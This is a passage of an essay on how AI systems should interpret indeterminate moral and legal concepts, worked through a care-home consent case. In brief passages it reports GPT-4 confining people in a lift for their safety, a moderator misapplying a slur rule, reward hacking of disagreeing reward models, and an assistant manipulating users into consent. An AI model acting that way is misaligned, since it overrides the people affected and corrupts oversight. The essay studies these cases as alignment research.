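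More exact wording doesn't remove the need to know a rule's purpose. *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (Endicott, 1997) discusses an Ontario regulation that forbade taking a bullfrog around Ottawa unless its tibia, or shin bone, was at least five centimetres long. The drafters may have chosen a measurement to avoid vague words such as "adult". But a curved tibia might measure four centimetres against a ruler and six with a tape, and a frog might have one long tibia and one short one. If the purpose was to let young frogs grow up, a warden could reasonably let someone keep a fully grown frog with curved bones.

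The consent question on the care home's form also has a purpose. If the purpose is to stop staff from forcing treatment on people who resist, this resident isn't resisting and the answer is yes. If it is to give people control over how their lives end, the answer is no, because she signed a refusal. If it is to protect the home from legal claims, the answer is whatever a court would say. The manager who designed the form may remember which purpose she had in mind, or she may have had all three and never needed to choose between them. Hart expected this of people who make rules for the future. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, he thought they were handicapped both by ignorance of the facts and by a "relative indeterminacy of aim".

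### Three ways to repair a word

When neither facts nor purposes settle whether a word applies, people can still change how they use it. Shapiro and the linguist Craige Roberts describe three ways to do this. Speakers can keep the old word and decide whether it covers the new case, let the word have several senses, or coin new terms.

American legislatures decided the case by counting brain death as death. This repair is quick because every existing law that mentions death then applies to brain-dead patients without being rewritten. But those laws all apply at once, including any whose purpose doesn't fit these patients. In the care home, the manager could rule that a signed refusal determines consent once dementia is advanced, and her ruling would then apply to every form that mentions consent.

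"Mother" is more likely to end up with several senses. People can call Ana the genetic mother and Beth the birth mother, and rely on context when they say just "mother". This works as long as everyone keeps track of which sense is meant, and AI systems may not. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model told to minimise harm could switch unpredictably between a narrow, physical sense of "harm" and a broader one.

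New terms make the difference harder to overlook. Medical ethics already uses "assent" for the agreement of patients, such as children, who can't give full consent. With that word, a nurse can truthfully record that the resident refused antibiotics while she was competent and assents to them now. Bradley similarly proposes replacing "harm" with concepts that have fewer problems. But statutes, contracts and the home's own forms still use the old terms, and somebody has to say what they require. Recording both facts also doesn't settle how much assent should count against an earlier refusal.

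Facts can make one of these repairs more convenient than another, but they don't make any of them true. If a word's meaning had not settled a case, a stipulation, or decision to apply the concept in a certain way, can be wise or foolish, fair or unfair, but not an accurate report of what the word already meant.

### When judges run out of law

Judges have long faced this problem, since they usually have to decide a case even when a word in the rule is unclear. Hart thought judges make new law when a case falls outside the settled core of a rule. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, he held that they must then balance competing interests in light of the circumstances. On this account, a judge who decides whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers roller skates adds to the rule.

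Dworkin denied that judges have to do this. He imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who considers several theories of what the past cases stand for and discards those that fit the cases badly. If more than one theory survives, he adopts the one that presents the law in its best moral light. On this view, the losing side had no right to win, even if nobody knew this beforehand.

Dworkin's example of courtesy shows why he thought past usage could not settle such questions. People can't work out from a list of courteous acts what courtesy requires in a new setting, where the opposite act may be the courteous one. They have to ask what courtesy is for, and they may disagree about that while still talking about the same practice. A nurse who followed Dworkin would ask why consent is worth respecting and then apply her answer to the resident.

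Dworkin and Dresser knew the same practices and still disagreed about Margo. Dworkin could reply that one of them was mistaken, since disagreement doesn't show that there is no right answer. But that doesn't help a nurse who lacks the abilities of Hercules, Dworkin's ideal judge. She needs a way to proceed while the two disagree.

Endicott thinks the law is indeterminate in some cases and that skilful interpretation can't remove all of the indeterminacy. One of his main reasons is that "clear case" and "borderline case" are themselves vague, so even a theory on which judges should treat the two differently leaves them unsure when to do so. He concludes that judges sometimes can't carry out what the law requires or decide like cases alike, although people expect them to do both.

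If the care home's manager rules that staff should follow a resident's present wishes in early dementia and her signed statement in advanced dementia, the home will at some point treat two almost identical residents differently, because dementia progresses gradually. The home could avoid this by always following present wishes or always following the signed statement, but a resident who is barely forgetful has a much better claim to change her mind than one who no longer recognises her daughter.

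Endicott thinks judges should rule even when the law doesn't settle a case, because resolving disputes is an important duty in its own right, separate from their duty to apply the law. Two neighbours who can't agree about a boundary need a ruling even if the old deeds don't determine where it runs. If he is right, a question about the resident's consent can be a legitimate request for a ruling, as long as the nurse and the AI both understand it as one.

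Legal systems limit the judge's choice in such rulings. Precedent requires judges to follow some earlier decisions they disagree with, so a judge can't choose a new reading of a statute just because she likes the defendant. She also publishes her reasons, so later judges can see which facts mattered to her, and an appeal court can reject her method of interpretation as well as her result. These constraints make it harder for her to decide for reasons she wouldn't defend in public, though they don't supply a missing answer.

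Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, gives precedent an even larger role. He argues that judges mostly reason by analogy from one case to the next, and that this lets people with different values live under the same law. They can accept a result and a modest reason for it without agreeing on any deeper principle, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". The care home's staff might all agree not to force tablets on a resident who spits them out, even if one nurse is thinking about autonomy, another about kindness and a third about avoiding paperwork.

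One objection to analogy is that any two cases are alike in countless ways. The resident resembles a competent patient who accepts treatment, because she swallows the tablets willingly, but she also resembles an unconscious patient with a signed refusal, because she can't reconsider the refusal. Someone has to decide which likeness matters. Sunstein concedes that analogy alone can't settle this, but he thinks general principles are more dangerous. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, in which the Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation. Sunstein argues that Holmes was really relying on a very general idea of public welfare, without testing it against more modest principles that explained the earlier cases equally well.

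Precedents aren't permanent either, even when they have lasted for decades. Sunstein once listed *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, among the law's fixed points. In 2022 the court overruled it, saying that following precedent was a norm but "not an inexorable command". This mattered because people who had relied on the ruling lost its protection.

### Precedents and constitutions for AI

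In Anthropic's original version of Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, and an AI model uses them to criticise and rank replies in place of human raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that such a model may apply a principle more consistently than a crowd of tired raters who each understand it differently. It also notes that this consistency could be a loss, because the raters' varied readings are more likely to reflect unusual cases. If half of the raters count a yes obtained by deception as consent and half don't, the developers can at least see the disagreement, whereas a single model that always takes one side would hide it.

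He and colleagues compare the method with the legal system and find that it lacks most of the legal system's safeguards. As they describe it, the method draws principles at random without checking whether they apply to the case, keeps no record of what the drafters meant, and provides no appeal. Some principles, such as choosing the "most acceptable" reply, are very vague. Others conflict, as when one public exercise produced a proposal that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another that it should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

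They also describe what can happen when a model fills the gaps itself. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift and told it to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic and a strict lockdown asked to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, but later let them out because keeping them there might do more harm than good. Asimov's laws don't specify whether confinement counts as harm, and GPT-4 had no court to ask in the story.

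He and colleagues propose two remedies, which are to rewrite ambiguous rules and to tell models how to interpret them. They tested both on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, measuring how far a panel of AI models disagreed about whether a reply broke a rule. Their measure, entropy, is highest when the panel is evenly divided. For a yes-or-no judgement it is:

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

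Here p is the share of the panel that says yes. A panel split five to five has an entropy of 1, and one split nine to one has an entropy of about 0.47. Both remedies reduced entropy significantly.

Lower entropy shows that a rule has become clearer, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the new rule is right. The home could eliminate disagreement about consent by defining it as a signature, or as swallowing a tablet. Whoever rewrites the rule is stipulating what consent means, so it matters who that is and whether anyone else can object.

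A team at the University of Washington, with funding from OpenAI, has proposed guiding AI with a collection of cases. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, whose author has since begun working with the team, describes the method. The researchers started with legal questions people had posted on Reddit and with existing case studies. They showed legal experts several possible AI replies, from a refusal to detailed advice, and asked what would change their preference. In a case about legal strategy for a mobile game company, for example, it could matter whether many of the players were children. A language model then varied each case by changing the features the experts had named, and members of the public judged how an AI should reply.

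This could work well for the care home. Clinicians might say it matters whether the resident resists treatment, whether a doctor witnessed her statement and how painful the treatment is. The staff could then judge a dozen variations and might agree on nine. That would give the AI some settled cases and show it where the staff disagree. But the method varies only the features that the experts thought of, and a concept with open texture can fail because of one that nobody considered. When the essay was written, nobody had trained a language model on such a collection.

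Public deliberation offers a broader source of authority. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on principles for an AI. The participants submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes, according to He and colleagues. The resulting public constitution had 75 principles and overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public constitution performed as well on general tests as one trained on Anthropic's and showed less bias.

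Two groups of participants disagreed strongly about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that principles with majority support would govern the model even when it was helping someone who had voted against them. Voting can therefore decide what a shared system will do, but it gives a particular resident less reason to accept treatment she once refused.

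The procedure also affects the result. In another experiment that He and colleagues mention, choosing rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them personally made participants more concerned with fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off. Many people would consider that an improvement, but it means that whoever designs the deliberation influences what the public decides, much as the wording of a question influences a nurse.

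Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think the underlying problem is how developers represent values. Rankings record what people choose but not why, and principles written as plain text leave the model to infer how they fit together. They give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur, even though the rule against slurs presumably existed to protect them. They propose "thick models of value", which would record what a value is for and how it supports other values, so people could trace a decision in a new case back to something they had already endorsed. They also want society to renegotiate its rules much faster than legislatures do now.

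Such a record would help with the slur, because the moderator missed the rule's purpose. It would help less with the resident, because the signature and the willingness each connect to a good reason for caring about consent. The model could show the staff where those reasons diverge, but the staff would still have to choose between them. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical so far.

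### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company expects to need such a document even for much more capable models. Intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success can be tested objectively. But models often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree", and intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs to make.

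"No answer to find" could mean that there is no correct answer, or only that people don't agree on one. OpenAI doesn't have to decide which, because either way it needs a rule that people can read and argue about. The company compares its approach to a written constitution supplemented by case law. The Model Spec contains general principles, lists of considerations for difficult cases and short examples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable replies. When staff find that reasonable people interpret a passage differently, they can revise it. OpenAI reports that its contributors often reach real consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely.

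In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that asks models to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) allows a model to point out consequences that a user has overlooked and help the user reflect. But the model should not act as if the user had already made the choice it expects this reflection to produce.

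For the care home, this would rule out treating the resident on the grounds that the nurse would probably have said yes. But it gives no guidance on what to do if the nurse reflects for a week and remains torn. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, also complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations all support, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness if the examples are supposed to work like precedents, because a ruling that cars are vehicles does little to settle whether roller skates are.

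Anthropic has put more emphasis on giving reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a long document for the company's Claude models that explains its intentions and the thinking behind them. Like the reasons in a judge's opinion, these help a reader reason about cases unlike the examples, and they give critics something to dispute.

### Who may decide for whom

Whoever stipulates an answer needs the authority to do so. *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes an order of authority in Anthropic's document, in which the company's legitimate decision-making processes come first, then the businesses that use Claude in their products, and then the people who talk to it. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar chain of command, from the company to developers to users. OpenAI says it does not want models to use the company's view of what is good for society to decide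 which instructions to obey, because the company would then be ruling on morality very broadly.

A chain of command determines whose instruction a model follows when two conflict. In the care home, the AI company would come first, the home second and the nurses third. The resident would be in the chain only if she talked to the system herself. Yet she is the one with pneumonia, and the others would be defining her consent. The right to instruct an AI therefore can't be the same as the right to decide what counts as another person's consent.

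Different people can settle different parts of the question. The manager can decide what a box on the form means, because the form belongs to the home. A nurse can decide how to offer the tablets. Neither can override a legally binding refusal by defining consent as present willingness. If the law doesn't make clear whether the refusal binds them, they may need a court or whoever has legal authority to make medical decisions for the resident. The resident could have helped by writing in her statement what should happen if she later seemed content and accepted treatment, though she may not have imagined that she would.

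Someone with the authority to decide may still decide unfairly. The home's owners might prefer the reading of consent that takes less nursing time, and a relative may stand to inherit. The AI should not make the stipulation either, especially if it scores better when a care plan is easy to complete. Judges are expected to hand over cases in which they have a personal interest, and the home could apply the same rule to its staff. It could also ask someone who speaks only for the resident to challenge the proposed decision before it takes effect.

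Suppose the person with the authority decides that the staff should treat her. The AI could store this as a fact, "present willingness counts as consent", or as a stipulation with a limited scope. A useful record of the stipulation would include the exact question, the facts and options the AI presented, who decided and on what authority, the reasons they gave, the cases the decision covers and a review date. The choice-blindness experiments showed that the reasons people give may not be what actually moved them, but the next person can still learn from those reasons what the decision was supposed to achieve.

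The difference matters when another resident with advanced dementia cheerfully agrees to sign her savings over to a visitor. An AI that has learned that present willingness counts as consent will see nothing wrong. If the AI instead has a record of the stipulation, it will find that it covered antibiotics for pneumonia and that the manager's reason was to spare a contented woman a preventable death. That reason doesn't support letting a resident give away her savings, so the AI should send a new query.

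Keeping the decision revisable has drawbacks. Families make plans based on the home's rules, and a later change can't undo a treatment or bring back someone who died without one. An AI that benefits from a revision may also try to bring it about. Armstrong and colleagues warned of this risk in any learning process that people can modify while it is running. Courts and OpenAI reduce the risk by requiring changes to be explicit. The home could do the same by letting only a named person change the rule, in writing and with reasons, and by keeping the old version on record so anyone can see what changed and who changed it.

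## How should an AI act while the question stays open?

The resident still has pneumonia while the staff consult a lawyer or argue about what consent means. Suppose her doctor suggests giving her antibiotic tablets for three days, stopping at once if she resists, and meeting on the third day to decide whether to continue. The AI that drafts her care plan now has three options to compare, although nobody has settled which reading of consent applies.

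A full course still scores 0 if her earlier refusal governs and 10 if her present wishes do, and withholding antibiotics scores 10 and 0. The short course overrides her refusal only briefly and gives her a fair chance of recovery, so let it score 6 and 7:

| Option | Refusal governs | Present wishes govern | Equal-weight average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full course | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
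| No antibiotics | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Short course | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 |

### Averages and worst cases

A very cautious rule would let the AI act only when the same action is best on every admissible reading. No option in the table is best on both readings, so the AI would have no plan to offer. It could still discard a plan that does worse than another on both readings, such as letting the day and night nurses disagree, which scores only 2.

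Averaging always produces a plan. If w is the weight given to present wishes, the options score:

full course = 10w

no antibiotics = 10(1 − w)

short course = 6(1 − w) + 7w = 6 + w

The short course is preferable whenever w is between about 36 and 67 per cent, so the staff wouldn't have to agree on an exact weight, though they would still have to say what the weight means.

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (J. R. G. Williams, 2014) shows why it is difficult to choose an action when a question has no determinate answer. It borrows an example in which Alpha, who is completely selfish, is about to enter an imaginary machine called the Cabinet, and someone called Omega will come out. If Alpha invests some money now, Omega will be rich. Investing is worth 100 to Alpha if Omega is Alpha and −100 if not. Refusing is worth 10 if Omega is Alpha and −90 if not, because Alpha can spend the money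 on a party. If the machine has an even chance of destroying Alpha and producing someone else, the averages are 0 for investing and −40 for refusing, so Alpha should invest. But if the machine changes everyone who enters so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, Alpha may know everything that will happen and still have no probabilities with which to weight these payoffs.

If consent is indeterminate in this case, the nurses are in the same position. A weight of one half on each reading can then only express how much the home has decided that reading should count, not the chance that it is correct.

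The worst-case rule doesn't need weights. It ranks each option by its lower score, so the short course comes first with a 6.

### Best on some weighting

Isaac Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, permits any option that is best on at least one weighting the decision-maker hasn't ruled out. His main example concerns probabilities, but his theory also covers people whose values are indeterminate. If the staff have ruled out no weighting, he permits all three options. He then lets them choose the one with the best worst case, which is the short course.

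Williams takes a stricter view, which he calls an "anti-compromise stance", that an option must be best on one of the readings taken alone. That excludes the short course, because a full course is better if present wishes govern and no antibiotics is better if the refusal governs.

Whether it suits the care home depends on which readings of consent are admissible. A nurse might think consent depends partly on what someone signed and partly on what that person accepts now, much as Armstrong's factory reward could be a weighted mixture of colour and shape. If that reading is admissible, the short course may be the best option under it, and Williams would then have to permit the short course too.

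Now suppose the doctor thinks three days of tablets will probably fail, and the daughter says her mother would have hated any treatment at all. The short course now scores only 4 on each reading. The worst-case rule still selects it, because the other two options each score 0 on one reading. But it is not the best option under any weighting, since the full course scores at least 5 when w is one half or more, and withholding does when w is less.

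Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, use an example with the same structure to compare the worst-case rule with Levi's and with a more permissive one called maximality. Maximality discards an option only if some single alternative beats it on every weighting. Applied to the care home, the rules give these results:

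| Rule | Short course scores 6 and 7 | Short course scores 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Act only if all readings agree | no plan | no plan |
| Equal-weight average | short course | full course or none |
| Best worst case | short course | short course |
| Maximality | any of the three | any of the three |
| Levi (first step) | any of the three | full course or none |
| Williams (readings unmixed) | full course or none | full course or none |

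Levi objects that maximality gives the same answer in both columns, even though the short course is sometimes best in one and never best in the other. He compares choosing an option that no permissible weighting makes best to believing something one has already ruled out. He also points out that choosing at random between the other options can beat the safe one. If the staff tossed a coin between a full course and none, the expected score would be 5 on either reading, higher than the safe option's 4.

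A nurse could reply that the resident would get either a full course or none, not an average, and that each is a complete failure on one reading. This is a good reason to prefer the short course, unless the scores already reflect how bad a complete failure is. In that case the nurse is counting the same thing twice, and Levi is right.

The worst-case rule also gives a strange result when the home decides several cases together. Suppose two residents are in exactly the same position. Short courses for both score 8 in total on either reading. A full course for one and nothing for the other scores 10 on either reading, so under the rule the home would treat one woman and not the other. Levi discusses a similar problem that troubled the statistician Peter Walley, in which someone who plays safe on two separate bets wins nothing, while taking opposite risks would have guaranteed a profit. Levi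 answers that anyone who expects both bets should consider them together. That is sensible with money, but neither resident should go without treatment to raise the home's total score.

Levi's own rule also has the side effect that whoever lists the options, including an AI, can affect which of them are permissible. If a court forbade the home to withhold antibiotics, the short course at 4 and 4 would beat the full course whenever present wishes got less than 40 per cent of the weight, so Levi would permit the short course again. He doesn't consider this irrational, because the options were never comparable on a single scale.

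### Making up one's mind

Williams suggests that people facing an indeterminate choice should pick at random among the options that are best on some reading. Picking at random would also treat identical residents differently, unless the choice bound the home afterwards. In a later paper, *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams calls such a binding choice "mind-making". Someone who can't tell whether a drunken remark counted as a promise has to decide, and in doing so resolves to treat similar remarks the same way in future.

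Williams argues that nobody can condemn the result from a neutral standpoint. A critic who says the home should have respected the signed refusal relies on a reading of consent that is no better grounded than the home's. He admits that the person who decides may still feel uneasy, because the same process could easily have led to the opposite decision. So when one option is clearly permissible and another is only arguably so, he would choose the first. For example, someone who has promised a bird something blue, and has a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork, should bring the spoon.

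Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, extends this account to choices between conflicting values. On his view, it also covers a nurse who fully understands "consent" but is torn between the plans. Ruth Chang denies that these choices are cases of indeterminacy.

If an AI made up its own mind, it would in effect be making a stipulation about someone else's consent. If Williams's argument is right, a decision-maker can't be criticized for choosing the wrong reading, but that doesn't give the AI the authority to choose.

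### More caution as the concept splinters

Armstrong proposes that an AI should become more conservative when its reward splinters, and very conservative when it splinters badly. Designers already know how to make an AI cautious, but he complains that their methods offer little guidance on how cautious it should be. The difficulty is easy to see in a formula that combines averaging with the worst-case rule:

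cautious score = average − c × half the gap between the two readings

The formula gives the plain average when c is 0 and the worst case when c is 1. The short course, at 4 and 4, scores 4 whatever c is, while the full course scores 5 − 5c, so the AI switches to the short course once c passes 0.2. The formula doesn't determine c. Under Armstrong's proposal, c might stay near 0 for ordinary residents, whose present wishes match what they signed, and rise towards 1 for this resident, but somebody would still have to decide how fast it rises.

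Armstrong notes that his proposal closely resembles inverse reward design, a method for robots in new surroundings that Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues developed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The robot treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. A designer who was thinking only of grass and dirt may leave lava out of the reward. The robot works out which true goals would have led a sensible designer to write that reward, and avoids plans that would be terrible under some of them. In inverse reward design the robot doesn't know which goal is the true one, while Armstrong emphasizes cases where the goal is known but the features that define it have become uncertain.

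*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to make the robot cautious. The robot can maximise the worst-case reward of each situation or of a whole course of action, or it can compare rewards with those of a baseline. In the care home, the choice of baseline would decide the recommendation. If the baseline is no antibiotics, the short course, which scores 6 and 7, is 4 points worse on one reading and 7 points better on the other, while the full course is 10 worse and 10 better. Giving no antibiotics then has the best worst case, because its difference from the baseline is zero on both readings. If the baseline is a full course, the same calculation recommends a full course. A worst-case rule of this kind departs from the baseline only when another option is at least as good on every reading.

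### Staying out of ambiguous situations

Armstrong also wants an AI to avoid creating situations in which human concepts break down. In a 2019 essay, *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, he considers a race of willing slaves and, from Douglas Adams's fiction, an animal bred to want to be eaten. Once such creatures exist, there may be no good way to treat them, because freeing the slaves would frustrate them and refusing to eat the animal would disappoint it. People can avoid the problem by building robots that aren't conscious and growing meat in vats instead. Armstrong therefore gives such situations an automatic penalty, which other preferences can outweigh. He accepts that this favours the status quo, but thinks it is better to be prudent than reckless about values.

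One of Armstrong's readers gave another argument for the penalty. An AI that is good at maximising will bring about whichever situation it rates highest, so people will have to live in a situation it badly overrates, whereas they only miss an opportunity when it badly underrates one. Armstrong later agreed. Something similar happens in training. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a language model trained on the average score of several reward models quickly finds replies that some of them wrongly score highly when they disagree. Its main finding is that conservative initial training made this kind of exploitation worse when the model went on learning, which is a warning against relying on early caution alone.

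Another reader asked what the penalty would mean for people who already lived in a happier world than ours but couldn't conceive of liberty. It would presumably favor keeping them there. Armstrong replied that he was trying to work out the values of a specific person at a specific time, so their current values deserve special weight. This is a reasonable answer for someone contemplating a strange future, but it is less helpful for the resident, because the staff can't agree on whether her values today or those of twelve years ago should count.

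She is already in this situation, but the home can avoid making it worse. For example, the staff can avoid hiding the tablets in her pudding, which would raise the further question of whether swallowing them unknowingly is a third kind of consent.

### No neutral option

Waiting is sometimes the cautious choice, but it can score worse than acting now even when it would improve whatever is eventually done. Suppose the doctor is due in an hour, and waiting for her would improve either plan by one point. If the staff expect to choose at random after she arrives, waiting scores 6 on each reading (half of 10, plus 1), while acting now on that reading scores 10. Williams discusses a puzzle of this kind from the philosopher Adam Elga. One solution is to compare whole plans instead of single steps. "Wait, then treat" scores 11 if present wishes govern, and "wait, then withhold" scores 11 if the refusal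 does, so the best plan on either reading begins by waiting. Williams doubts that this solves every version, because people can't plan for every contingency.

However, a three-day wait leaves the resident untreated for that time. A full course of antibiotics would then be less likely to save her, while a plan to withhold them would be unaffected. In practice, waiting means acting on her refusal, even if the staff describe it as keeping an open mind.

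Armstrong's favourite historical example is the American president's power to stop states from leaving the union. The constitution seemed to forbid secession, but it was unclear whether the president could prevent it, because the question had never come up. Lincoln claimed war powers to stop secession. His predecessor had held that it was illegal but that the federal government couldn't stop it, so doing nothing was one of the disputed answers.

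A stricter form of caution would forbid anything that might be wrong on some admissible reading. Williams mentions a principle like this, which extends the idea that people shouldn't risk doing something wrong. In the care home it would forbid both giving a full course and withholding one. It might also forbid the short course, because someone who takes the signed refusal strictly could say that three days of antibiotics violate it as completely as ten. In that case the short course scores 0 and 7, and it is no longer a compromise because the full course is at least as good on both readings.

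*The Specification Trap* argues that the difficulty is general. Even a system that keeps a list of unbeaten options, like the designs Wang criticises, has to choose one when it acts. It can use an implicit weighting, but that assumes a common measure, which the paper says does not exist. It can choose arbitrarily, but then it can no longer claim to be following human values. Or it can ask a person every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions.

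The care home calculations mostly support this. Averaging requires weights, and the worst-case rule treats a 6 on one reading as comparable with a 0 on the other. Levi and Williams avoid such comparisons, but their rules often permit more than one option. But the paper's objection to arbitrary choices is too strong. A home that rules out forcing tablets on residents who resist, then picks at random between two other plans, is still following human values as far as those values can guide the choice. Asking a person is also practical if such cases are rare.

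Armstrong expects that people can keep these cases manageable. He thinks extending a moral concept by a few reasonable steps may be enough, without a theory that covers every possible world. If workers in his factory remove odd objects before they reach the robot, the robot doesn't need to know what a rube really is. If a few get through, it needs a way to handle those few. Likewise, the home doesn't need a complete theory of consent to decide about antibiotics for one contented woman, and people have never had to settle how to treat a willing slave race because they have never created one.

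This depends on the AI noticing when a case is odd. One of Armstrong's readers imagined that the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot would see two ordinary objects and have no reason to hesitate before taking them away. Armstrong treats detection as a matter of degree and doesn't claim that an AI will detect every such case.

*The Specification Trap* notes that AI systems change the situations people are in, which is a reason to expect more odd cases over time. Its example of an assistant that manipulates users into consenting is one such case, because the assistant can do this only after people have come to trust it. But the paper criticizes values that developers fix once and stop revising. Armstrong's small extensions avoid that criticism if people keep making them and the AI acts cautiously enough in the meantime that people can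 still change their minds.

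## Could longer reflection or a more capable AI supply the answer?

The doctor will reconsider the resident's antibiotics in three days, which gives the home little time to settle what consent means. An AI that modeled the nurses well enough might not have to wait for them. It could predict what they would say after years of thought and with every relevant fact, and act on that instead of what they say this week.

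Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In its simplest case, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls A Fred's decision and B his volition, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. In the full proposal, a very powerful AI would act on what humanity would agree it wanted if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured further in one another's company.

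Yudkowsky has terms for what can go wrong. "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable or random, so that a nurse might end up on either side depending on which colleague she talked to. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when she would object whether or not the home treated the resident. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. The distance is short if the extrapolated nurse has only found a letter withdrawing the refusal, because today's nurse would agree as soon as she read it. But if the extrapolated nurse has spent ten years studying personal identity, today's nurse might need a long education before she agreed, or might find the answer incomprehensible.

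When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down safely. It also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Neither rule helps the home much. A programmer knows no more about consent than the nurses do, and the second rule leaves it unclear whether the AI should be slower to override the resident's refusal or to let her die of a treatable illness.

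Yudkowsky also noticed a difficulty with extrapolating the resident herself, whose consent is in question. If an AI extrapolated a person with Alzheimer's disease entirely on her own, she might lack the complexity to want what other people would call rescue. But if the AI first restored her memory and understanding, it would be consulting someone much more like the woman who signed the refusal. Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether carers should listen to that woman or to the resident as she is now, and the AI would have to take a side before it could start extrapolating.

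Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, describes it as far too difficult for a first advanced AI. Under the proposal, the AI should leave a matter alone when extrapolated people disagree about it, as they might about pizza toppings. That is sensible for toppings, but the home has to decide what to do about pneumonia.

### Who does the thinking

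Wei Dai worried that human judgement, like machine learning, fails in unfamiliar conditions, and gave the example of a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. A player's gut feelings formed in a much narrower range of situations, so they are a poor guide to whether switching off the game would be wrong. Leaving it running isn't automatically safe either, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere. One reader trusted reflection even less than instinct, because people have reasoned their way to grand theories that require killing a whole class of people, and a gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops them.

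In 2018 Dai proposed idealised people as a guide for AIs. They might be detailed computer emulations of human brains, living together in a safe virtual world where nobody could manipulate them. Rohin Shah preferred real people with something at stake, partly because of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Someone who reflected in comfort might never have learned what Hitchens learned.

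Another participant replied that idealised people needn't stay comfortable. If they think some experience would improve their views, they can choose to have it, and unlike real people they can wait until they are ready. Shah accepted this and withdrew the objection.

The reply answers Shah, but it relies on people's judgement about what improves their judgement. One nurse might expect to understand consent better after a month at the resident's bedside. Another might think that being so close to the resident would bias her, and spend the month reading what a hundred patients wrote before they became ill. Both would be choosing sincerely, but they could disagree more after the month than before it.

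### Questions that humans can't answer for an AI

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that AIs will have to do some of this reflecting themselves. Philosophers often test a definition against unusual cases, then revise the definition or their intuitions about the cases until the two fit. Carlsmith compares this to an AI handling situations unlike its training data, since both involve extending a concept from familiar cases to strange ones.

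His main example is manipulation. A highly capable AI will be able to predict people's reactions far better than any advertiser or parent can, so it will constantly face choices about influence that no human has faced. It can't always ask for help with them, because the situation may be too complicated for a human to follow or there may be no time. Asking can also raise the same problem, because the AI may foresee that one description of the case will lead the human to answer A and another to answer B. The care home's AI is in this position when it chooses between "Does the resident agree?" and "Has she authorised it?" It could ask the nurse which wording is fairer, but it would have to choose a wording for that question too.

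Carlsmith concludes that AIs must be good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposed to do it. He calls this philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no objectively correct way to extend current moral practice to, for example, medical experiments on pigs. People may still care whether an AI extends their concepts as they would, even if their way of doing so is an accident of human psychology that nobody can fully describe. Teaching an AI to do this would then be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them mathematics. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of such philosophy and worries more about whether they will do it.

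He also thinks people can exaggerate the problem. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone, and it can often ask about the rest. Unclear cases may also matter less. For example, it is hard to say whether a self-replicating computer pattern is alive, but the pattern lacks much of what people value in living things. This argument is reasonable for the pattern, but the resident's illness is just as dangerous even though her consent is unclear.

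Carlsmith accepts that different people would extend the same concept differently, and treats this as part of the familiar question of whose values an AI should follow. But a single nurse might also reach different conclusions depending on how she reflected, so deciding that the AI should follow her doesn't settle which conclusion it should act on.

### The small pale fellow

Stuart Armstrong has a more basic doubt about current models. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, the first of two 2026 posts with that title, he argues that most of the ways alignment can fail are failures to extend values properly to new situations. He considers this harder than extending scientific concepts. Biologists could drop the idea of a "life force" when they no longer needed it, but an AI told to prevent human suffering must not drop the concept of suffering just because its new model of the world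 works without it.

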